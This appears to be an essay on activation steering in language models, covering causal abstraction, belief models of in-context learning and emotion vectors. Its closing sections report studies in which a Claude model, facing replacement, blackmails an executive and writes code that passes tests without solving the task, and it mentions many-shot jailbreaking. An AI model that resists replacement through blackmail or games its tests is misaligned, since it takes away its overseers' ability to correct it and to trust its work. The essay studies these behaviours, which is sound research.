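Measurements in six model architectures matched this formula to two decimal places. An alignment of 0 means that the activation has no component along the neuron's direction, and 1 means that it points exactly in that direction. In the worked example, g is 1 at α = 3 and 10 at α = 30.

In Qwen and Llama models, the text collapsed into repetition or scrambled words when g reached about 1.4 to 1.7. Liu describes the activation beyond this point as pinned to the neuron's direction whatever the input. That seems too strong, because at g = 1.4 the activation's alignment with that direction is 0.81, and it still has a cosine of 0.58 with its original direction. In the worked example, the same g gives "bridge" about 79% of the time and the correct city about 21%, so the prompt still affects the output.

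Steering can disrupt a passage of text more easily than a single prediction. If steering gives an intrusive word a 10% chance of appearing at each step, a twenty-word sentence has an 88% chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. This would help explain why text breaks down while the prompt still has some influence.

Gemma models collapsed much earlier, at a g of 0.31, when the activation had turned about 17 degrees. Liu links this to Gemma's activations lying mostly along one direction. If most of an activation is common to all prompts, the part that distinguishes prompts is small, and a modest push could outweigh it. This is a plausible extension of the limit law, but the law doesn't predict where the collapse will occur.

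### Leaving the region of valid text

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. It assumes that ordinary activations lie in or near a limited region of activation space, and that later layers handle an activation less reliably the further it is from that region. On this account, moderate steering keeps activations close enough for the model to write valid text, but strong steering moves them too far away.

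Xu and colleagues separate a model's preference for a concept from its utility, meaning its ability to produce a coherent and relevant answer. Suppose the prompt asks for a restaurant review and the steering is towards positive sentiment. Praise for the food shows the intended preference. A readable complaint shows the wrong preference but has equally good utility, while a string of food words and symbols has poor utility. To measure both, they prepared a positive and a negative answer to each prompt. Preference is the log-odds of the positive answer against the negative one, and utility depends on the combined probability of the two. This measure of utility is rather narrow, since it doesn't count good answers that use different words.

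They model the decline in validity with the curve

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the activation is closest to the region, L sets how quickly it leaves, and p sets how steeply validity falls. Positive and negative steering have separate parameter values. Utility is a constant plus a multiple of D(α), so it peaks near α = 0, then falls and levels off. Preference also includes a term in α multiplied by D(α), so it rises almost in a straight line while D(α) is near 1, then bends as validity declines.

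Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from a Gemma model and a Qwen model, and most fits accounted for over 95% of the variation. The fits are weaker evidence for the region than they may seem, because D(α) alone has six adjustable numbers, three for each direction, and such a flexible curve can fit a smooth rise or fall that has some other cause. The researchers assumed the region exists and did not measure any activation's distance from it. They also left normalisation out of their analysis.

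Besides activation steering, the experiments tested scaled-up changes to the model's weights, which the limit law doesn't cover. The push from a weight change depends on the current activation, and therefore on the prompt, so the prompt can still have an effect as the push grows. Utility fell in much the same way, so a model can lose the ability to write valid text even when the intervention still varies with the prompt.

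*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) supports the region account more directly. It uses a model trained on activations to keep steered activations closer to normal, which helps most at large steering strengths, as the account predicts. But leaving the set of ordinary activations can't be enough to ruin the text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a steered activation almost certainly matches none that any prompt could produce, yet gently steered models often write well. So the distance from ordinary activations must matter, or perhaps the direction of departure.

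### Angle and length

Adding αv to an activation changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects in seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Probes trained to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations worked about as well when every activation had the same length as with the full activations, but were close to chance when they had only the length. For one sentiment dataset and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with the direction alone and 53.4% with the length alone. Information about these concepts is therefore almost entirely in the activation's direction.

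Aparin and Gaintseva then steered by setting each activation's length and its alignment with the concept independently. The table gives the perplexity of ordinary text as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets. Higher values are worse.

| Alignment with the concept | Original length | 1.2 times the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
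| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Changing the activation's angle caused most of the damage. At an alignment of 0.7, or a 45-degree angle to the concept, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly affected how well steering produced the intended behaviour. Length mattered less under ordinary additive steering, where rescaling the steered activation to its original length changed little.

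An activation's length matters even though normalisation discards it. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information once the concept takes up a large share. Another possible explanation comes from the derivation of the limit law. Each later layer receives a normalised activation but adds its output to the unnormalised one, so a longer activation changes direction less. If those layers are responding badly to a disturbed activation, reducing their influence could help.

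Aparin and Gaintseva also found that text quality depends on more than the activation's length and its alignment with the concept. When they held both fixed and rotated the remaining part of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), perplexity rose by around 22%. This fits the idea that some activations support valid text better than others, even when they contain the same amount of the steered concept.

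### What remains unexplained at middle strengths

The three accounts are compatible. Under all of them, a small push can have its intended effect without doing much damage. The limit law and the region account both predict that performance will level off under extreme steering, but only the limit law predicts which words the model will produce. The angle measurements also fit the limit law. If an activation pointed entirely along the steering vector, the activation's length would be the only trace of the prompt left at that position, and that length reveals almost nothing about the concepts tested.

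At middle strengths, the prompt, the steering vector and the later layers all have a substantial effect, and none of the accounts reliably predicts the result. The limit law doesn't apply yet. The simplified model explains why a word's probability can rise and then fall, but it leaves out grammar and facts, so it can't predict whether a steered summary will contain a false statement or a broken sentence. The region account only fits a curve to the decline after the experiment. Angle and length are better units for measuring an intervention, but they don't explain why the same intervention works on one prompt and fails on another.

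*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that the success rate rises and then falls with the steering strength α in every model and method tested. The best range of α, and how wide it is, vary with the concept, the prompt and the method. In two of the models, vectors taken from probes needed an α about twenty times larger than difference-of-means vectors did to have a similar effect.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why steering affects prompts differently. A model represents more concepts than its activation space has independent directions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Each prompt has an ideal path from its current activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many examples will usually point partly along this path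 and partly to one side. The sideways part can strengthen either the target concept or its competitors, depending on which other concepts are involved. Gao and colleagues argue that one can estimate the size of the sideways part from the difference between the two activations, but not whether it will help or hurt. If so, some of the unpredictability would remain even with a better choice of α.

Some of the damage may come from a small part of the steering vector. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sensitive behaviour is to changes in the vector along different directions, and finds that a small fraction of those directions causes most of the misbehaviour. A correction based on this finding improved open-ended text in all 25 conditions tested. Two vectors of the same length could therefore do very different amounts of damage, and a description based only on length would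 not capture the difference.

A model's output is easier to predict under extreme steering than under moderate steering. Near the limit, someone who knows the steering vector, the final normalisation and the output matrix can calculate the next-token probabilities without knowing the prompt or running any of the layers. This simple law of the architecture is a mechanistic high-level description, and it applies even though the text it predicts may be nonsense.

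## Does every high-level description hold only for some interventions?

The limit law predicts a model's next word well under extreme steering, but it fails with no steering because it leaves out the prompt. A description such as "the model wants to answer the user's question" works well with no steering but fails under extreme steering. We can't say whether either description is correct without knowing which interventions it should cover.

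The theory of causal abstraction defines when a small causal model correctly describes a large one. Its standard definitions include a list of the interventions on which the two models must agree. Some descriptions hold for every intervention, but many useful ones hold only for some.

### Two routes to one result

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) note that people can explain human behaviour in terms of neurons firing or in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask what would make a model of these mental states faithful to a model of the neurons. Their answer refines a definition from *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017).

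One of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples is a gas. A litre of it contains about 10²² molecules, and a low-level model would follow the motion of each one. A high-level model has only a few variables, such as temperature and pressure. To compare the two models, we need a map, τ (tau), that translates states. It takes the motions of all the molecules and returns the temperature and pressure. We also need a map, ω (omega), that translates interventions. It might take the change that a flame makes to the molecules' motions and return "raise the temperature".

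There are then two ways to predict what heating does. We can change the molecules' motions, work out what happens next and apply τ to the result. Or we can apply ω first, raise the temperature in the high-level model and let its equations give the new pressure. The high-level model is correct if both routes lead to the same result for every allowed intervention i:

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

Here L(i) is the state the low-level model reaches under i, and H(ω(i)) is the state the high-level model reaches under the translated intervention. If the models involve chance, the probabilities must match. Every high-level intervention also needs at least one low-level counterpart, so that it corresponds to something one could do to the system.

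For a steered language model, L is the network and i adds αv to an activation. H could be a small model made of beliefs and desires, or one made of features. In the first case, ω might translate "add 4v at layer 15" as "make the model more preoccupied with the bridge". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that many methods for studying a network's internals, including steering, fit this scheme.

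### The allowed interventions are part of the definition

Rubenstein and colleagues treat the list of allowed interventions as part of a causal model, along with its equations and probabilities. They imagine a room with two light bulbs and a switch that nobody can reach. People can darken a bulb by removing it but can't light one, so the allowed interventions are removing either bulb, removing both, and leaving them alone. They note that their main examples of correct high-level models would no longer be correct if more interventions were allowed.

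In a simple example from Beckers and Halpern, the low-level model records an object's mass m, height h and velocity v. The high-level model has only its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Suppose we set only the mass. The mass by itself is compatible with any pair of energies, so ω translates this intervention into the high-level model as doing nothing. But doubling the mass doubles both energies, so the high-level model is wrong when it predicts no change. If we only allow interventions that set all three quantities together, the same high-level model is correct, and Beckers and Halpern call it sensible and useful.

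Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave conflicting results. The total combines LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, with HDL cholesterol, which is protective. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another through HDL, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. If every available diet had changed only LDL, the total would have predicted heart disease well.

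A list of allowed interventions can also be too short. Beckers and Halpern show that under Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, two unrelated models can each count as a correct description of the other if the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) also notes that a sparse list weakens the connection between the two levels. By contrast, *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) develops a framework that considers all possible interventions. The energy model would fail a standard as demanding as agreement on every possible change to the low-level system.

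### A unit that stops working when pushed too far

Suppose a network has a unit x that detects a concept, such as a bridge in a photograph. On ordinary inputs, x is near 0 when the concept is absent and near 1 when it is present. The network answers yes when

x − 3·max(0, x − 2) > 0.5

The subtracted term is zero until x passes 2, and then grows three times as fast as x. The network therefore outputs yes when x is between 0.5 and 2.75, and no otherwise.

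The obvious high-level description is "The network answers yes if the concept is present." To test it, we have to decide which values of x count as "present". The table compares a broad reading, where any value above 0.5 counts as "present", with a narrow reading, where only values near 1 count as "present" and only values near 0 count as "absent".

| x | x − 3·max(0, x − 2) | Network's answer | Prediction on the broad reading | Prediction on the narrow reading |
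|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3 | 0 | No | Yes | None |
| 5 | −4 | No | Yes | None |

On the broad reading, setting x to 5 makes the concept present. The high-level model predicts yes and the network answers no, so the description is false. On the narrow reading, x = 5 corresponds to no high-level state, because the unit never takes that value on ordinary inputs and its ordinary behaviour doesn't tell us whether 5 means a very obvious bridge or nothing at all. The intervention then has no translation, and the description is correct for the interventions that have one.

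People who agree on everything the network does in this example can still disagree about how much someone asserts by giving the description. The narrow reading is safer, but it excludes a correct prediction at x = 2.5. Adopting it only after seeing the failure at x = 5 is also suspicious.

### Which activations have a high-level counterpart?

Geiger and colleagues allow for the narrow reading by letting τ and ω be partial, so that some states and interventions can be left untranslated. If ω translates an intervention but τ can't translate the resulting state, they count the description as wrong by default. To keep x = 5 from refuting the description, one has to exclude the intervention itself. According to *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), the purpose of the allowed sets is to exclude interventions that have no high-level equivalent.

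Geiger and colleagues also give a rule for which interventions a high-level description covers, and the rule doesn't depend on where the description fails. An internal value has a high-level meaning only if some input produces it. They apply the rule to a small network that classifies two pairs of shapes as alike if both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does. Each of the four positions can hold one of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs. The neurons could take any real value, but the experimenters use only the values that those inputs produce. In what they call an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input and replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input.

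If we apply this rule to whole activations, it excludes even gentle steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proved that a steered activation almost certainly matches none that a prompt could produce. If we apply the rule only to the strength of one feature, it allows much more. We could set the bridge feature to 6 in a soup recipe, since passages about San Francisco produce a 6, but we couldn't set it to 80. Experimenters therefore have to choose which part of the activation the rule covers.

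### Maps that are too flexible

Someone could also keep the description by saying that the concept is absent at x = 5. If "present" covers only the values between 0.5 and 2.75, the description is correct for every x, but it explains nothing, because we have defined the concept's presence as whatever makes the network answer yes. A second output could expose this problem. Suppose the network also writes a caption that names the bridge whenever x is above 0.5. At x = 5 it answers no but still names the bridge, so neither "present" nor "absent" predicts both outputs.

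Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this kind of freedom can make almost any description succeed. They let researchers transform each layer's activations in any reversible way before matching them to an algorithm's variables. Under their assumptions, one can then align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that performs the task. The assumptions are fairly mild:

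- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers.

Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments without the last assumption, using language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task that requires keeping track of names. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They trained a flexible, non-linear map between this algorithm and each model, and tested it with interchange interventions. For randomly initialized, untrained models of every size, the algorithm predicted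 the result correctly 100% of the time. It was less accurate for the two smallest models after full training.

A map like this can't describe how an untrained model solves the task, because the model doesn't solve it. Part of the explanation is that the map itself learns to solve the task. When Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. Linear maps, which can only rotate the activations, came close to full accuracy in the largest model only after the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps.

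Given these results, a perfect match is very little evidence for a mental description if researchers can choose any map from activations to beliefs. The same is true of a match with a circuit. For a match to be good evidence, the map has to be simple or work on cases not used to choose it. The theorem doesn't show that mental descriptions still hold under extreme steering, since it covers only activations that inputs can produce.

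A simple map is also easier to refute at high strengths. If the strength of the bridge feature measures how much the model is thinking about the bridge, and the relationship is linear, then the model should be thinking about the bridge ten times as much at 80 as at 8. An experiment could refute that prediction, but not a map that can give 80 any meaning at all.

### Agreement on average

Real networks rarely match a high-level model exactly, so researchers measure how closely the two agree. Geiger and colleagues' version requires a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. In the threshold example, if a researcher adopts the broad reading and sets x to 0 or 1 in 99 tests out of 100 and to 5 in the remaining test, the description scores 99%. If half the tests use x = 5, the same description scores 50%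 on the same network. *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by contrast, uses the largest disagreement, so even one allowed test at x = 5 counts against the description.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should therefore state the distribution of interventions as part of any claim about accuracy. In one kind of test, an experimenter replaces each high-level variable, with probability p, by its value from another input. The test is mild at p = 0.1 because most variables keep their values, while at p = 0.5 about half of them change. Asiaee treats scores at different values of p as evidence for different claims, even when the description and the network stay the same.

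Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory doesn't tell researchers which interventions to use. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers. In the first few layers, it was accurate to describe the model as storing the numbers separately. By layer 11, the only accurate description was that it had already added all three. In between, descriptions that involved adding two numbers first were each only partly right.

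Pîslar and colleagues used different descriptions for different inputs, and for some inputs they gave no account of the internal steps. Covering more inputs made the combined description less accurate, so they report both coverage and accuracy. One could similarly use a mental description for gentle steering and the limit law for extreme steering. The combination would predict more than either description does alone, but someone would have to specify the steering strength at which to switch between them.

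### Explanations that hold over a limited range

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal generalisation can explain something even if it has exceptions. It has to be invariant under some interventions, meaning that it would still hold if someone changed the cause in those ways. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far it is stretched, until the stretch is large enough to deform the metal. Despite that limit, the rule explains why a spring stretched by two centimetres pulls twice as hard as one stretched by one.

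On this view, "The network answers yes if the concept is present" can explain the network's ordinary answers even though it fails at x = 5. It holds for a range of values of x, and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes x from 0 to 1. A description that held only at the unit's actual value would explain nothing. Invariance is a matter of degree, and the rule that the network answers yes when x is between 0.5 and 2.75 is better in this respect because it holds for every value of x.

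Woodward also requires that an intervention used to test whether one thing causes another affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Extreme steering may not meet this condition. Adding a huge bridge vector increases the bridge feature, but normalisation then shrinks everything else in the activation, including information about the question. If the model stops answering the question, the cause may be the lost information rather than the strengthened feature.

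Defenders of mental descriptions could use this point to say that the intervention both made the model more preoccupied with the bridge and made it forget the question, much as a diet can change two kinds of cholesterol. That seems reasonable, as long as they commit in advance to how they translate the intervention into mental terms. "Preoccupied and forgetful" predicts fluent talk about bridges, so a model that repeats one word would still count against that description.

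### Repetition as a real pattern

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett suggests another way to judge descriptions. A pattern is real, he argues, if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data piece by piece. He illustrates this with 900-dot pictures of alternating black and white blocks, printed with different amounts of random noise. If 1% of the dots are wrong, we can describe the blocks in a sentence and list the nine exceptions at about 10 bits each, which is far shorter than the 900 bits needed to list every dot. If each dot has a 50% chance of being wrong, describing the blocks no longer shortens the list.

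This suggests that a mental description of a steered model should become less useful gradually. At low strengths, "it is answering the question and likes to mention the bridge" predicts most of what the model writes. As steering gets stronger, the exceptions multiply until the description and a list of its exceptions are together no shorter than the text itself. On Dennett's test, there need not be an exact strength at which the model stops having beliefs.

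Extreme steering produces repetitive text that has a very short description. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens writes "happiness" 1,000 times. Listing the tokens takes about 15,600 bits, while the instruction "Write 'happiness' 1,000 times" takes a tiny fraction of that. Random sampling makes the text less regular, but it still compresses well. In the earlier example, where the model picks "happiness", "joyful" or "laughter" with fixed probabilities, a good code needs about 1.6 bits per token, or a tenth of the original length. By Dennett's standard, extreme steering has produced a real pattern.

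It isn't a pattern of belief and desire, though. Calling the model "obsessed with happiness" does point to the right words, but an obsessed person would write sentences, respond to interruptions and give different answers to different questions. If, under that description, a second "happiness" straight after the first has a one-in-a-million chance, a code based on it needs 20 bits for each repetition, more than the 16 bits needed with no description. If we drop the expectations about sentences and questions, only a list of likely words remains, and calling the model obsessed adds as little as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

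A good description of a model should compress its responses to many prompts, because any single output might be regular by accident. Including many prompts strengthens the case for such a description near the steering limit, where one set of next-token probabilities describes all the responses.

### Do extreme states defeat every high-level description?

An extreme state can have a high-level description, meaning a small model that predicts what the network does in that state, even when the output is gibberish. For the threshold unit, the rule about 0.5 and 2.75 gives the right answer for every x, including x = 5. For language models, the limit law replaces the whole network with a single list of probabilities.

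The literal claim is more plausible at middle strengths, but it would be hard to establish even there. Dennett counts a pattern as real whether or not anyone has found it, and no general procedure can find the shortest description of any given data. So even if researchers show that the descriptions they have tried don't work, they can't easily rule out that another would.

A weaker claim is that descriptions made for ordinary states fail in extreme ones. This is true of "yes if the concept is present" on the broad reading, and probably of most mental descriptions of a model that repeats one word. It can also be true of mechanistic descriptions. A researcher who labels a feature by looking at values from 0 to 8 has no more evidence about 80 than someone who describes the model's beliefs, so predictions based on the label may be wrong there. The limit law avoids this problem because it is based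 on the network's architecture, which doesn't change with steering strength.

Even if every ordinary description fails, a different simple description may fit. When x is set to 5, the description in terms of the concept fails, but the one in terms of the interval still holds. Similarly, under extreme steering, the model can no longer be described as answering questions, but the limit law still holds. This counts in favour of mechanistic description as a general approach, since it can supply a description that works. It doesn't show that the particular features or circuits researchers identified in ordinary text still apply, since these may have failed along with descriptions in terms of beliefs.

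Someone who favours mental descriptions could also switch to a new description and call the heavily steered model delirious. This would correctly predict disordered text, but it would apply equally well to a model that repeats "happiness", repeats "bridge" or writes random punctuation. To predict which of these the model will do, one would still need the steering vector and the output matrix.

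## How far do beliefs and emotions predict a steered model?

A model steered so strongly that it writes "happiness" a thousand times is about the hardest case to describe in mental terms. With gentler steering, beliefs have been used to predict how often a model will give a particular answer, and emotions to predict whether it will cheat or use blackmail. Some of these predictions are very accurate, but only over a limited range of steering strengths.

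### Steering as a change of prior belief

If a prompt contains fifty exchanges in which an assistant answers questions like a psychopath, the model tends to answer the next question in the same way, even without steering. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that examples and steering both change the model's belief in a "latent concept", such as the psychopathic persona.

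They describe this belief with Bayes' rule. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. According to Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds beforehand (the prior) plus a term for how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering changes the prior.

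In the main tests, every example fits the persona, so each one raises the persona's log odds. In practice later examples matter less, so the nth adds A/n^δ, where A and δ are constants. With δ = 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first. Together, N examples add roughly γN^(1−δ), where γ = A/(1−δ). If they all counted equally, the total would be proportional to N.

For steering, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the concept as a direction in its activations, and that the log odds of the concept rise in a straight line as the activation moves along that direction. Adding the steering vector m times then adds a fixed amount, a·m, to the log odds. The amount is the same whatever the prompt, which is why they call it a change to the prior and not a kind of evidence. The full model is

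log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−δ)

Here m is the steering strength, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and b is the log prior odds without steering. The model gives the answer that fits the persona with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)).

Suppose a = 1.5 and b = −3, so the model starts out unlikely to adopt the persona. Suppose also that γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, so nine examples add √9 = 3 to the log odds.

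| m | Log odds, no examples | Probability | Log odds, nine examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.5 | 1% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 3 | 95% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 10 | 12 | over 99.9% | 15 | over 99.9% |

Each unit of steering adds 1.5 to the log odds, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability. Raising m from 2 to 3 adds 32 percentage points with no examples but only about 4 with nine.

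The model also predicts how many examples it takes for the persona to become more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−δ))

With these numbers, N* is 9 without steering. It falls to 2.25 at m = 1, so three examples are enough, and rises to about 20 at m = −1. A small change in steering can therefore greatly change how many examples the model needs. Bigelow and colleagues point out that this matters for many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving.

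### Tests on personas

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't seem to have the persona just by agreeing with everything.

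The researchers varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the fitting answer over 100 prompts. They fitted the four constants to these averages separately for each persona, leaving out a few steering strengths at a time and predicting the results at those strengths. Across all five personas, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. The predicted values of N* correlated with the observed ones at 0.97.

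Correlations were similar in other models, at 0.98 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.97 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation was a little lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, for a task without personas, in which the model had to learn from examples that the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" had swapped meanings.

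This is impressive for a formula with four constants, since each fit covered 725 averages. The formula also makes the fairly bold prediction that the effects of steering and examples simply add. If they do, someone could measure each effect separately and then predict the results of using both.

The correlations make the task look somewhat harder than it was. With many examples in the prompt, the probability was close to 1 at nearly every steering strength, so those cases were easy to predict. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than it fits individual responses. Steering had no clear effect on the behaviour of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, perhaps because the model represents the concept differently or because the steering vector was poor.

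### Where the belief formula fails

According to the formula, stronger steering should always make the persona more likely. With the constants above, the model should be almost certain to give the fitting answer at m = 10. But Bigelow and colleagues found that at large strengths, the probability of the fitting answer moved towards chance (50%), even after many examples.

Their main results therefore cover strengths from −3 to 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. They explain in a footnote that unlimited steering pushes activations outside the region where the probability of a concept, given the activation, is defined. They report seeing this happen, so they concentrated on strengths where belief changed steadily in one direction.

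The correlation of 0.98 comes from inside this range. The fits used 29 of the 33 strengths tested, which is the number left after dropping ±5 and ±10. The researchers usually held out three neighbouring strengths at a time, so the hardest prediction was probably extending the curve from about 1.5 to 3. Nobody used the formula to predict results at 5 or 10, where it would have been badly wrong.

It's reasonable to apply a description of belief only to activations that express a belief, but the researchers found the edge of that region by seeing where the formula failed. The formula has no term that would give the edge in advance. The edge varied by persona and was furthest out for narcissism, where steering had the weakest effect at low strengths. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether the model still has a belief beyond the edge, perhaps represented non-linearly, or whether the region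 covers everything the model can believe about the concept.

The limit law may explain the fall to 50%. If steering is so strong that the question no longer affects the answer, the model will give the same probability of "Yes" to every statement. Suppose that probability is 90%. The model then gives the fitting answer 90% of the time when that answer is "Yes" and 10% of the time when it is "No". There are equal numbers of each, so the average is 50%. Any other fixed probability gives the same average, which can therefore look like indecision even if the model has a high probability of answering "Yes" to every statement.

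### Is this belief in the ordinary sense?

The most natural reading of "belief in psychopathy" is that the model believes the assistant in the conversation is a psychopath, since psychopathy itself can't be true or false. The examples are good evidence for this belief, and the model uses it to predict what the assistant will say next. Steering makes the model more confident in the same belief without giving it any evidence.

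Other evidence should then affect this belief too. If the model were told that the earlier answers came from an actor rehearsing a part, it should become less confident that the assistant is a psychopath. It should also be able to use the belief to make other predictions, such as that the assistant would lie to a friend. Bigelow and colleagues tested only direct answers to the persona questions. They assume that the model's belief in the persona equals the probability of the answer that fits it, so their tests don't measure the belief separately from the behaviour it predicts. A model with only a habit of answering in a certain style might produce the same results.

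Dennett would accept successful prediction as enough to attribute beliefs to a model, but the intentional stance is supposed to let us predict many kinds of action from the same few beliefs and desires. The belief formula predicts only one probability, though very well, and it contains no desires.

The steering part of the formula isn't distinctively mental either. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a simplified model, with no reference to belief, in which the log odds between "Yes" and "No" also change linearly with steering strength. Evidence of a linear relationship therefore can't favour one description over the other. The belief account does add a reason to expect that examples act as evidence and that their effect adds to the effect of steering.

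*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a second study from some of the same researchers, examines something closer to ordinary belief. Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. The study treats the average rating as the model's belief. These ratings can be more or less accurate, and they changed sensibly with the plot. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped further down.

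Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised anger and lowered happiness. The size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the emotions were on a map built from the model's own unsteered ratings. Distances on that map correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for pleasantness and intensity. Someone who knew only how people group emotions could therefore have made a decent guess about the side effects without looking inside the network, which is the sort of prediction a mental description should make possible.

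### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides the most striking evidence for mental descriptions. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters feeling each one. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of activations typical of each emotion, called an emotion vector.

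The vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, though only the number in the prompt changes.

The researchers also tested the model's preferences among 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions. Steering with an emotion vector while the model read an option also changed how much it preferred that option, and pleasant emotions made the option more attractive. This shows that the vectors influence the model's preferences, which the correlation alone could not establish.

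In the best-known experiment, the model plays Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of scenarios like this one. The released version rarely does so. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the early version's rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Steering away from calm produced some extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

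In programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly, the desperation vector also made it more likely to write code that passed the tests without solving the problem, and the calm vector made it less likely. The label "desperate" is very useful here. The vector came from stories about people, and someone who knew only what emotion it stood for could have guessed that it would encourage both blackmail and cheating. The two settings have no single kind of word or action in common, but a desperate person might well blackmail someone or cheat.

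Desperation also affected behaviour when it didn't show in the text. Steering away from calm made the model cheat, with obvious outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards desperation increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning stayed composed and methodical.

Anthropic argues that calling the model "desperate" picks out a measurable pattern of activations that affects its behaviour, though it doesn't claim that the model feels anything. The description is mechanistic as well as mental, since an emotion vector is a feature with a psychological label. The label is useful because it helps researchers anticipate what the feature will do in situations other than those used to find it.

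### Did anyone predict the effect of strong anger?

Moderate steering with the anger vector increased blackmail, but the effect reversed as steering got stronger. At high levels, the model instead revealed the affair to the entire company, giving up its leverage over the executive.

Unlike in the breakdown that the belief formula failed to predict, the model still treated the affair as damaging and used it against the executive. Its behaviour also makes sense as anger. Mild anger may make a person more willing to threaten someone, and fury may make them lash out even when it ruins their own plans. If we knew only that the anger feature makes hostile words more probable, we would expect a nastier email, but we would have no reason to expect the model to send it to the whole company.

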